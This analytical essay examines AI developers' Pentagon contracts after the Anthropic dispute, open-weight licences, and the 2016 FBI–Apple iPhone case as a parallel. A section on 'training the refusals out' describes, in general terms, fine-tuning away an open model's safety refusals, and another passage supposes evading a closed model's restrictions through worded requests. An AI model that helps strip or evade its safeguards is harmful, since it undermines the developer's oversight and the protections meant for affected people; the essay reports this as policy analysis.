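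OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful uses" on the Pentagon's unclassified platform. People familiar with the decision told Semafor that the company was comfortable with it because its models had so many built-in safeguards. On 26 February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He also said he hoped to reach a deal for classified work, and he announced one the next day, hours after the break.

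The part of the contract that OpenAI published allows "all lawful purposes". It forbids using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its policy, but OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post that relies partly on private sources, reports that almost all legal opinions rejected this reading.

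Altman soon admitted that he had rushed the deal and that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*. On 2 March OpenAI published new wording that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. Axios pointed out that the first version had mentioned only "private information", which would have left the Pentagon free to use location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

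Google followed in late April with a contract for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but requires Google to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware. It gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google can still turn down particular projects. In February, it had left a Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

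On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. It first named seven companies, including SpaceX (which now owns xAI), and then an eighth, Oracle. Nvidia went furthest, according to one unnamed person quoted in a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) reposted. It agreed not to use policies or model licences to restrict the Pentagon beyond what American law and the Constitution require, and it accepted that the Pentagon might use its models to develop autonomous weapons.

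According to a New York Times report quoted in a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Pentagon officials also hoped these deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use". In the game above, a developer that sees its rivals give way no longer gets the $8 million for holding, so it loses less by giving way too.

### How the terms compare with what Anthropic wanted

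| Developer | Uses allowed | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms it sought | Everything lawful outside its two restrictions | No mass surveillance, including analysis of bulk commercial data | None without human oversight | Under negotiation when the talks failed |
| xAI, February | All lawful uses | No further limit reported | No further limit reported | Not public |
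| OpenAI, after 2 March | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased personal data | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI claims full discretion |
| Google, April | Any lawful government purpose | Language against mass surveillance | Language against use without "appropriate" human oversight | Google must help change them on request |
| Nvidia, May | Anything US law and the Constitution allow | No further limit | No further limit | No restrictive policy or licence |

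Small differences in wording could have large effects. Anthropic's lawyers objected when the Pentagon wanted to promise human oversight of weapons "as appropriate", because the Pentagon would decide what was appropriate. Google accepted similar wording. Altman spoke of "human responsibility for the use of force", whereas Anthropic asked for human oversight. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* points out that someone can take responsibility for a strike afterwards without having been able to stop it.

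OpenAI's terms on surveillance are harder to interpret. In its last talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon reportedly insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of commercial data about Americans. Days later it accepted wording from OpenAI that seems to forbid this. The Pentagon may have objected less to the restriction than to Anthropic, whose questions about the Maduro raid had worried officials. Or the wording may forbid less than it appears to.

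Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thought the new wording was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. But *A Tale of Three Contracts* also quotes him explaining how a determined government lawyer could get around it. Surveillance law uses the word "surveillance" for intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that searching purchased records doesn't count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time. An analyst could then run a single search for people in Tulsa who had visited a mosque and booked a trip to New York, and claim that it wasn't surveillance, tracking or monitoring.

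Even if OpenAI's limits are as firm as the company says, the Pentagon can send each job to the supplier with the loosest terms. If OpenAI's software blocks a search, an official can try the same search with Grok. OpenAI's restriction then matters only for work that its model does much better than Grok does.

### What remains unpublished

Nobody outside the government and the companies can check most of these terms. In July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether they were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms it had denied to Anthropic.

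A lawsuit by The Intercept has since produced more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the Pentagon blacked out entirely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. That fits OpenAI's claim to have won more control than its rivals, but the government hadn't yet handed over Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks, which may have a similar section.

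### Attempts at a common front

Employees tried to organise a joint refusal before the deadline. Nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "stand together" against the Pentagon's demands, according to The Decoder. More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for the same restrictions as Anthropic's.

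The signatories of the joint letter thought the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (quoted in Reece, 2026). They would be right if giving in cost each developer $3 million in the example above, because a developer that knew its rival would refuse would then refuse too. If giving in cost nothing, knowing that its rival would refuse wouldn't stop a developer from giving in, because it could still earn more by taking the whole contract.

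Antitrust law may also have prevented the companies from coordinating. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, OpenAI believed that the law barred it from consulting Anthropic about terms, so the two never discussed them. Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to overcharge a customer, but lawyers can see a joint refusal to sell in much the same way. As part of its own deal, OpenAI instead asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle with Anthropic, but the dispute continued.

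The letter eventually gathered nearly 900 signatures, and employees of rival companies filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon deal. OpenAI still went ahead with the deal. In April, close to 600 Google employees signed another open letter against their company's deal, and Google also went ahead.

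Google's staff had more success in 2018, when protests and several resignations led the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing drone footage. Fortune (2026) compares the two episodes and finds that employees now have less power. By April 2026 xAI and OpenAI had already signed, so a refusal by Google could no longer keep equivalent technology out of classified work. In the example with a $3 million cost, Google would refuse only as long as OpenAI did. Even in 2018, the protest didn't stop the Pentagon from continuing Maven with other contractors and later using Claude in it.

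A law against a particular use would remove the developers' dilemma, because no company could win the contract by agreeing to that use. The law would also bind the Pentagon when it used an open-weight model. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would accept only the limits in US law, so Congress could impose restrictions that no single supplier could. As of late April, Congress had not passed any restrictions on military AI.

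### Licences for open weights

A ministry that already has an open-weight model on its machines doesn't need any developer's agreement to use it. The publisher can still object in advance by prohibiting certain uses in the licence.

Many open-weight licences don't restrict what a model is used for. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the licensed work as long as they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which grants similar rights, along with rights to the publisher's patents, and requires anyone who shares a changed version to say that they changed it. Neither licence forbids surveillance or military use, so the Pentagon could probably use gpt-oss for work that its contract with OpenAI doesn't allow it to do with the company's better models.

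Other publishers do restrict how their models are used. Meta's policy for its Llama models banned military use and espionage. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool from a Llama model anyway. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back. A few days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

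A publisher would struggle to enforce a restriction against a government. It would have to find out about the forbidden use, which is unlikely on a classified network. It would also need a court with jurisdiction over the government, and foreign governments can often claim immunity. In the United States, a copyright owner can sue the federal government for money but can't get an order that stops the use. Courts also haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights.

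Suppose a model's licence forbids a use that a ministry values at $4 million a month, and a court eventually makes the ministry pay the publisher $20 million. Five months of use would cover the payment, so a ministry that expected to use the model for years would have little reason to obey the licence.

Restrictive licences may still influence a government that wants to be seen following the rules, or a contractor that fears being sued. The Pentagon doesn't have that problem with Nvidia's models if the report about its agreement is correct. Reflection's terms with the Pentagon are not public.

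### Training the refusals out

A model can also refuse because its developer trained it to, which the Pentagon seems to have seen as a problem. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a contract document from the lawsuit includes a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected this wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Whichever version the parties signed, someone at the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals and had to ask OpenAI for them.

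A ministry that has a model's weights doesn't need the developer's permission to change what the model refuses. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests it should decline, which changes the same weights that store its other skills. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly removed most of an open model's refusals this way, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. The download also doesn't include the filters that a developer runs alongside its closed models.

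Some refusals can survive retraining. A model retrained to discuss weapons may still decline a request that an analyst phrases unusually, and the ministry may discover this only in the middle of an operation. The ministry needs engineers who know which training examples to use and how to test the result, and engineers with the necessary clearance are scarce.

Retraining can also make the model worse at other things. Suppose an office sends a model 1,000 requests a day. The model refuses 50 of them and answers 90 per cent of the rest correctly, which gives 855 correct answers. After retraining, it refuses only five. If its accuracy falls to 88 per cent, the office gets about 876 correct answers, more than before. If accuracy falls to 85 per cent, the office gets about 846 and is worse off, unless the refused requests were the ones it cared about most.

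Removing a model's refusals also doesn't give it skills it lacks. A model that can write a working cyberattack but declines to do so may need only a little retraining to comply. If its publisher removed those skills before release, as Tencent and Moonshot have partly done, the ministry has to train the model to regain them, which requires much more data and expertise.

### Hosts and contractors

A ministry that runs an open-weight model on rented servers still depends on the company that owns them. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud and AI services after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could do this without having made the model, because its terms forbid customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian also reported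 that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, so hosts, like developers, have an incentive to take the business that a rival gives up.

Contractors that build software around a model can set conditions too. A ministry that has the weights may still need a company like Palantir to connect the model to its databases. That company could refuse a particular job, but it would risk losing the ministry's other business.

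The Pentagon is less vulnerable to a host's refusal than most ministries are. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all accepted "lawful operational use" in May, so if one of them refused, the Pentagon could turn to the other two. A smaller country that runs open weights in an American company's data centre is protected against a refusal by the model's developer, but it would need its own machines and engineers to be protected against a refusal by the host.

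## How the FBI got into an iPhone without Apple in 2016

In 2016, ten years before the Pentagon replaced Claude, Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the Justice Department went to court to force it to. Six weeks later the FBI got into the phone with a tool from a small security firm, and the department dropped the case. The firm had nearly finished the tool before the department went to court, but the officials who said they needed Apple didn't know that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018).

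### What the court ordered Apple to do

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out later that day. The next day the FBI seized an iPhone 5c that Farook's employer, the county health department, had issued to him. The FBI had a warrant and the county's consent to search it, but not the passcode.

A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, and a computer making ten guesses a second can try them all in about 17 minutes. Apple's software prevents this by imposing delays after wrong guesses. If the user has turned on an optional setting, the software also makes the data permanently unreadable after ten wrong guesses.

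On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge in California, ordered Apple to supply software that would remove these obstacles on Farook's phone so that the FBI could guess the passcode. Apple publicly refused. On 25 February it asked Pym to withdraw the order and accused the government of seeking "dangerous power" (Tucker and Abdollah, 2016, *Apple asks judge to vacate order on locked iPhone*).

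In its *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), the U.S. Department of Justice said that the order concerned a single phone and that Apple could keep the software in its possession, then destroy it. Apple (2016) answered in a court brief that it would have to create a new operating system, and that adapting it to another phone of the same model would probably take only minutes. Apple added that FBI director James Comey had told Congress he would "of course" go back to the courts about other devices.

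### The unit that nobody asked

Two units in the FBI's Operational Technology Division worked on getting into locked devices. The forensic unit mostly helped with criminal cases, and the Remote Operations Unit broke into computers and phones, often with classified techniques. The forensic unit led the search for a way into Farook's phone. Its chief left this to a senior engineer, who asked around informally and kept no record of those conversations. When the chief asked whether he had checked with "everybody", the engineer said he had.

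The remote unit's chief told the Inspector General that nobody asked for his help before 11 February, ten weeks after the FBI seized the phone. At a managers' meeting that day, the head of the forensic section asked anyone with "any kind of solution" to come forward. The remote unit's chief knew that one of his vendors had finished almost 90 per cent of a method for that model and operating system before moving on to other work. He asked the vendor to complete it and didn't tell his colleagues. Five days after the meeting, the government applied for the order against Apple.

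The vendor came forward on 16 March and demonstrated its method to FBI leaders on 20 March, so the last tenth of the work took about a month. If the vendor had been equally far along in early December, a request then could have produced the method in early January, about six weeks before the court order. But it may well have been less far along in December, since it had been working on the problem for many months.

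The remote unit's chief blamed the delay on a "line in the sand" between national security tools and criminal cases. A 2002 Justice Department policy required the deputy attorney general's approval before investigators used classified technology in a criminal case. The forensic unit's chief thought there was only a preference against using such tools. But he said his engineer would have told contacts that the phone's contents might end up in a prosecution, which could have led those contacts to mention only methods they were willing to explain in court.

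Witnesses disagreed about whether anyone had mentioned the phone to the remote unit in December. The supervisor of the unit's chief originally said he had not mentioned it at the start, but changed his account after reading a draft of the report and finding an old handwritten note. The Inspector General could not settle the point. Even by the revised account, nobody prompted the remote unit to ask its vendors until mid-February. The forensic unit was looking only for methods its partners already had, so its search could not find one that needed another month's work.

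The FBI disputed part of this. It told the Inspector General that, according to a vendor representative, the company had developed the method unprompted and then offered it to the FBI. The Inspector General gave more weight to the remote unit's chief, who managed the relationship with the vendor. The remote chief's account also had support from the forensic unit's chief, who remembered complaining to him that he had sped up the work.

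### What the FBI bought

The FBI never named the vendor. In 2021 the Washington Post identified it as Azimuth Security, a small Australian company that makes hacking tools for governments. Vice's *Hacking Startup 'Azimuth Security' Unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone* confirmed this with its own anonymous source. iTnews' *Australian cyber security consultancy reportedly helped unlock San Bernardino iPhone* reports that the method combined several software flaws, one of them in code from Mozilla, to get past the phone's security.

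Senator Dianne Feinstein said at a 2017 hearing that the FBI had spent $900,000 to get into the phone. Techdirt's *Small Australian Company Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's IPhone For The FBI* gives a range of $900,000 to $1.3 million. The upper figure matches Comey's April 2016 remark that the FBI had paid more than he would earn in the seven years and four months left in his term.

For that price the FBI got "a tool that works on a narrow slice of phones," as quoted by WGBH (2016). It didn't work on any model newer than the iPhone 5c. According to BGR's *The True Story Of How The FBI Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's*, Mozilla patched the flaw the tool exploited about a month after the FBI unlocked the phone, without knowing that anyone had used it. The patch made the method useless. The FBI also decided it couldn't tell Apple about the flaw, because it didn't own the rights to the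 method.

Vice reported that the phone contained no messages or contacts the FBI didn't already know about. The San Bernardino police chief had warned that there was a "reasonably good chance" of finding nothing valuable.

### Why a working alternative ended the case

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a law dating from 1789 that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order that made the New York Telephone Company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled. Since then, judges deciding whether to compel a company under the Act have considered three factors:

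- how closely the company is connected to the case
- how heavy a burden the order would put on it
- whether its help is necessary

The Justice Department claimed that all three supported the order against Apple. To show necessity, it said that technicians from Apple and the FBI had discussed four other ways to get the data and agreed that none would work. One was to let the phone back itself up automatically to Apple's iCloud, where investigators could have collected the data. The county had made that impossible by resetting the account's password. The department later admitted that the FBI had told the county to do so, and Comey told Congress that this was a mistake.

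Apple replied that the government hadn't proved it needed Apple's help, partly because the government claimed it had no duty to ask other agencies. Apple quoted Richard Clarke, a former national coordinator for counter-terrorism: "Every expert I know believes that NSA could crack this phone." Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA could. But Apple was right that the government's search for alternatives was incomplete, although the option it had missed was in the FBI's own technical division rather than at another agency.

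On 21 March, a day before the hearing, the government asked for a postponement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for a Continuance* (2016) stated that the new method, if it worked, "should eliminate the need" for Apple's help. A week later, the government told the court that it had the data. The next day, in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016), Pym withdrew her order and dismissed both sides' remaining motions as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. She never ruled on Apple's objections, so the case set no precedent on whether a court can make a company write software to defeat its own security.

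A government negotiating with a supplier benefits from letting the supplier know that it has a good alternative. But if the government asks a judge to compel the supplier under the All Writs Act, a good alternative gives the judge a reason to refuse, because it makes the supplier's help less necessary. An official who tells reporters that the government has other suppliers could therefore damage its case in court.

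### The locked iPhone in Brooklyn

The government was fighting Apple over another iPhone at the same time. Drug agents in New York had seized it in June 2014 from Jun Feng, a suspected methamphetamine trafficker, but the government waited more than a year to apply for a search warrant.

Apple had helped investigators get into locked iPhones at least 70 times. It was prepared to do so again under a court order, and it supplied technical wording for the order. But the magistrate judge, James Orenstein, doubted that the law allowed such an order. He asked Apple for its view, and Apple opposed the request. Feng pleaded guilty in October 2015, but the government still wanted the data because it was investigating other members of the conspiracy.

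Orenstein refused the order on 29 February 2016 (*In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*), mainly because Congress had considered giving the government this power and had not done so. He also found that all three factors from the telephone case favoured Apple.

On necessity, Orenstein found that the government had contradicted itself. It told him it couldn't get past the passcode without Apple. Yet in July 2015, in an unrelated case in the same district, it had said that the Department of Homeland Security had technology for unlocking an iPhone. When Orenstein asked about this, the government said success depended on the particular device and software, and that the tool might erase Feng's data. Orenstein ruled that the government had to prove it needed Apple, and that the conflicting evidence did not prove it.

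The government's answer was inconvenient but reasonable. If a tool has a 90 per cent chance of unlocking a phone and a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything on it, while the manufacturer can unlock the phone safely, a judge would have to decide how much worse an alternative can be before the company's help becomes necessary. Similarly, a ministry in a dispute with an AI developer has to decide how large a capability gap it can tolerate before its threat to leave stops being credible.

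The government asked a higher judge to grant the order anyway. On 22 April 2016 it withdrew the request, telling the court that someone had provided the passcode the evening before. An alternative to Apple's help had again ended a case before a higher court could rule, this time without hacking. Orenstein's opinion still stands, and other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

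### Whether the FBI wanted the data or a precedent

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had suspected from the start that the FBI cared more about winning a precedent than about reading Farook's phone. It thought the Inspector General's report supported this suspicion. Clarke had said much the same about the FBI's motives during the case, and Apple quoted him in its brief.

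Some of the evidence came from an email that Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, sent to colleagues in August 2015. He wrote that the mood in Congress was hostile to a law on encryption but "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack", and he saw value in keeping their options open. Litt didn't work for the FBI, and he was writing about legislation rather than a lawsuit, but his email shows that four months before this attack, officials had thought about how one might help them.

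The forensic unit's chief told the Inspector General that he was frustrated when the vendor's success ended the case against Apple. He admitted asking the remote unit's chief why he had brought in a vendor at all. Amy Hess, the senior FBI official responsible for technology, feared that the forensic chief had known of a solution and kept quiet to win a favourable ruling. She raised this concern, which led to the inquiry.

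The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had hidden a working method. Comey and Hess had told Congress what they believed to be true, and the FBI had no way into the phone when Comey testified. The Inspector General blamed poor communication, but added that the forensic chief "may not have been interested in researching all possible solutions".

Hess's conduct also counts against the theory that the whole FBI wanted only a precedent. When a deputy told her that one section had no solution, she replied that she had asked about the entire division and told him to ask everyone else. That may have prompted the appeal at the meeting on 11 February. If the FBI had been set on continuing its lawsuit, it is unlikely to have asked every manager for a way to end it. The evidence better fits a divided FBI, in which one unit chief wanted the ruling, another wanted to open the phone, and leaders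 would have welcomed either.

Officials could also want a precedent for practical reasons. If the government held 1,000 locked phones covering 20 combinations of model and software, and each combination needed its own $900,000 method, unlocking them all would cost $18 million. The government would also have to keep buying new methods as manufacturers released new phones and fixed flaws. A favourable ruling from a higher court would make it much easier to demand the manufacturers' help with all of them. In February 2016 the government was in about a dozen disputes with Apple over locked devices. Azimuth's tool let the FBI open Farook's phone without Apple's consent, but it couldn't open Feng's, an iPhone 5s with more advanced security hardware.

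### Where the comparison with AI holds

Apple stood by its principle in the San Bernardino case and Anthropic kept its two restrictions in the Pentagon dispute, but neither company could stop the government from getting what it wanted from another supplier.

Officials in both disputes also misjudged their alternatives, but in opposite directions. The FBI told a court that it had no alternative when a vendor was a month away from providing one. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, but Michael later said that it had nothing ready to replace Claude. Each mistake suited the official's purpose at the time, since the FBI had to prove necessity and Hegseth wanted his threat to be credible. Neither was necessarily a lie, because people tend to check convenient beliefs less carefully than inconvenient ones. The forensic unit's chief, for example, never asked his engineer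 whom "everybody" included.

A company facing such a government should therefore be wary of official statements that a substitute does or doesn't exist. The government can't fully rely on what its own staff tell it either. At the FBI, the person who knew about the alternative dealt with the vendor and worked several levels below the officials who testified. A defence ministry could likewise miss a substitute if it asked its offices only which models they had already installed. It would learn more by also asking which models its contractors could have working within a month or two.

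### Where it breaks down

The FBI needed to get the data from the phone only once. After it had copied the data, Mozilla's repair did not harm the San Bernardino investigation, and a better tool the following year would not have helped it. A government that uses AI for intelligence reports or cyber defence needs the work done every day, against opponents whose tools are improving, so it has to consider whether its substitute will still be good enough next year.

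Some government AI work does resemble the FBI's job. An agency that captures a large archive of foreign documents may want a model to translate and sort them once. If an open-weight model can do this accurately, the agency can download it, finish the job and ignore every later release. For work like that, a developer's refusal has little effect, even if its own model is much better.

Quality also mattered less to the FBI. The messages on a phone are the same whoever unlocks it, so Azimuth's method was as good as Apple's help as long as it left the data intact. A substitute for an AI model usually produces different work, some of it worse. The FBI could tell at once whether the phone had opened, but the ministry may not notice the substitute's errors.

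An open-weight model is the better substitute in another respect, because no developer can change its own software to disable a model that a ministry has already downloaded. Mozilla accidentally made Azimuth's method useless by fixing one flaw.

The FBI also got its result by defeating the protection on Apple's own product. A ministry that switches from Claude to ChatGPT or an open-weight model doesn't bypass any protection on Anthropic's product. A closer parallel would be a ministry that kept using a closed model and got around its restrictions with cleverly worded requests. The developer could then fix the weakness in its next update, as Mozilla did, and the ministry would have to find another way around the restrictions.

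Azimuth's success also spared Apple a ruling that might have gone against it. Once the government had what it needed from the phone, it no longer had grounds under the All Writs Act to demand Apple's help. The existence of substitutes did not bring Anthropic similar relief. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI and still declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

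## Why a government that can switch may still punish

Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (March 2026) quotes Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: "The correct response is to just cancel the contract and walk away." During the negotiations, Amodei repeatedly offered Anthropic's help in moving the Pentagon off Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Hegseth instead threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and three days later announced that he was shutting the company out.

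Hegseth first threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other customers' orders. He never used it against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on whether it can override a supplier's use restrictions. An order might have let the Pentagon use its existing copy of Claude as it liked, but the Pentagon would still have depended on unwilling Anthropic staff to train later models.

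### How punishment changes the bargain

A better substitute improves what the government gets if the talks fail, but the government can also use a designation to make failure worse for the developer. The Pentagon's contract was worth only about two days of Anthropic's revenue, but the company told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

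Suppose that dropping a restriction would cost a developer $500 million in lost staff and customers, and that the government's contract earns it $100 million. If the government can only leave, the developer will keep its restriction and let it go. Now suppose a designation would cost the developer another $2 billion if it survived in court. With a probability p that it survives, refusing costs the developer, in millions of dollars,

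100 + 2,000p

which exceeds $500 million once p is above 20 per cent. A developer's willingness to refuse therefore depends partly on what it expects from judges.

Anthropic refused anyway. It may have cared more about its two restrictions than about the harm the designation could do, or expected to win in court. Rozenshtein called its case "very strong". Punishment can also attract customers who sympathise with the target. Harris and Cho note that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban. Some people also uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal.

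Once a developer has refused, punishing it doesn't give the government the use it wanted. The punishment may even hurt the government, because it also loses the developer's model for permitted work. So the government needs some other reason to carry out the threat.

### Possible reasons for the designation

A government that can't yet replace a model has reason to press its developer hard, and Michael later admitted that the Pentagon had no replacement ready. This fits both the threat to compel supply and Trump's warning on 27 February that Anthropic would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it wasn't helpful during the phase-out. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon may have wanted the designation as leverage for a deal it still needed. But a permanent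 exclusion is poorly suited to keeping a model, and Amodei had already offered an orderly transition.

Deterring other suppliers is a better explanation for such a public punishment. On 9 January Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. If Anthropic had won an exception, other developers would probably have asked for one. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that Trump and Hegseth announced the measures on social media before officials had begun the formal process. She thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic, and presumed the intended audience was other AI companies and defence contractors.

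However, the Pentagon soon accepted wording from OpenAI that seems to limit surveillance, which is odd if it wanted to discourage developers from asking for limits. It may have wanted to discourage public refusals but not private bargaining. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and competes with the labelled developer, told the Pentagon that the label would have a chilling effect on its relationship with the technology industry.

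Michael instead argued that Anthropic's restrictions could affect contractors' work. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that he told CNBC that a company whose policy preferences were "baked into the model" would pollute the supply chain and leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armour. If the Pentagon cancelled only its own contract, an arms manufacturer could keep using Claude in its engineering, and Claude might refuse some of the work or do it badly. This worry has some basis, since Anthropic's general usage policy forbids using its models to design weapons, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts*. Body armour isn't a weapon, though, and Michael didn't give an example of armour that Claude had made worse.

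Lin noted that Michael hadn't mentioned subcontractors in the memo that justified the designation. She also pointed to ordinary rules that already bar contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to companies the government has excluded. Those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a contractor's ordinary Claude subscription, so the rules may not have fully resolved Michael's concern.

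Hegseth's announcement went much further than that concern required. He said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are defence contractors and among Anthropic's biggest investors, so the ban, read literally, would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

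Dean Ball thought the motive was political. He told Metz that the Pentagon seemed to dislike Anthropic's "general political vibe" and to want to "destroy its entire business". Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". Both statements and the Pentagon's acceptance of OpenAI's terms fit Ball's account. But the administration had awarded Anthropic its $200 million agreement in July 2025, when the company's views on AI safety were already well known. Hostility to those views probably made the punishment harsher, but it doesn't explain why it came in February.

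These explanations can all be partly right. Dependence on Claude explains the threat to compel supply, and concern about contractors could justify keeping Claude out of defence work. Neither explains why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Deterrence and political hostility are much better explanations for that.

### What the California court decided

The two designations rested on different laws. The one before Lin relied on a 2010 law covering the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that Congress had aimed this law at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

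The Pentagon's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo, which Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Pentagon regulations assign this risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. His main concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He repeated this concern in a 17 March court declaration, but the declaration he filed a week later discussed only the risk from model updates. The government eventually accepted that Anthropic had no access to a deployed model.

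Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, in violation of the First Amendment. She cited the Defense Production Act threat as evidence that officials didn't really consider the company a saboteur, since the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. She gave similar weight to Michael's email of 4 March and to the government's later talks about Mythos.

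Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the 2010 law. Any one of the three grounds would have been enough for Anthropic to win, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). However, she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

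### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The other designation relied on a 2018 supply-chain law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September, two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit's panel, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. They decided that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

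Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority cited cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic had since resolved them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

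The wording of the two laws explains why one designation could fall and the other stand, but not why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government acted because of what Anthropic had said in public. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of advocacy.

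Some of the timing supports the D.C. Circuit. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it conditional on the contract term. But newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and the government's own lawyers weakened its position by telling Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. She took this as an admission that Anthropic couldn't have escaped the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

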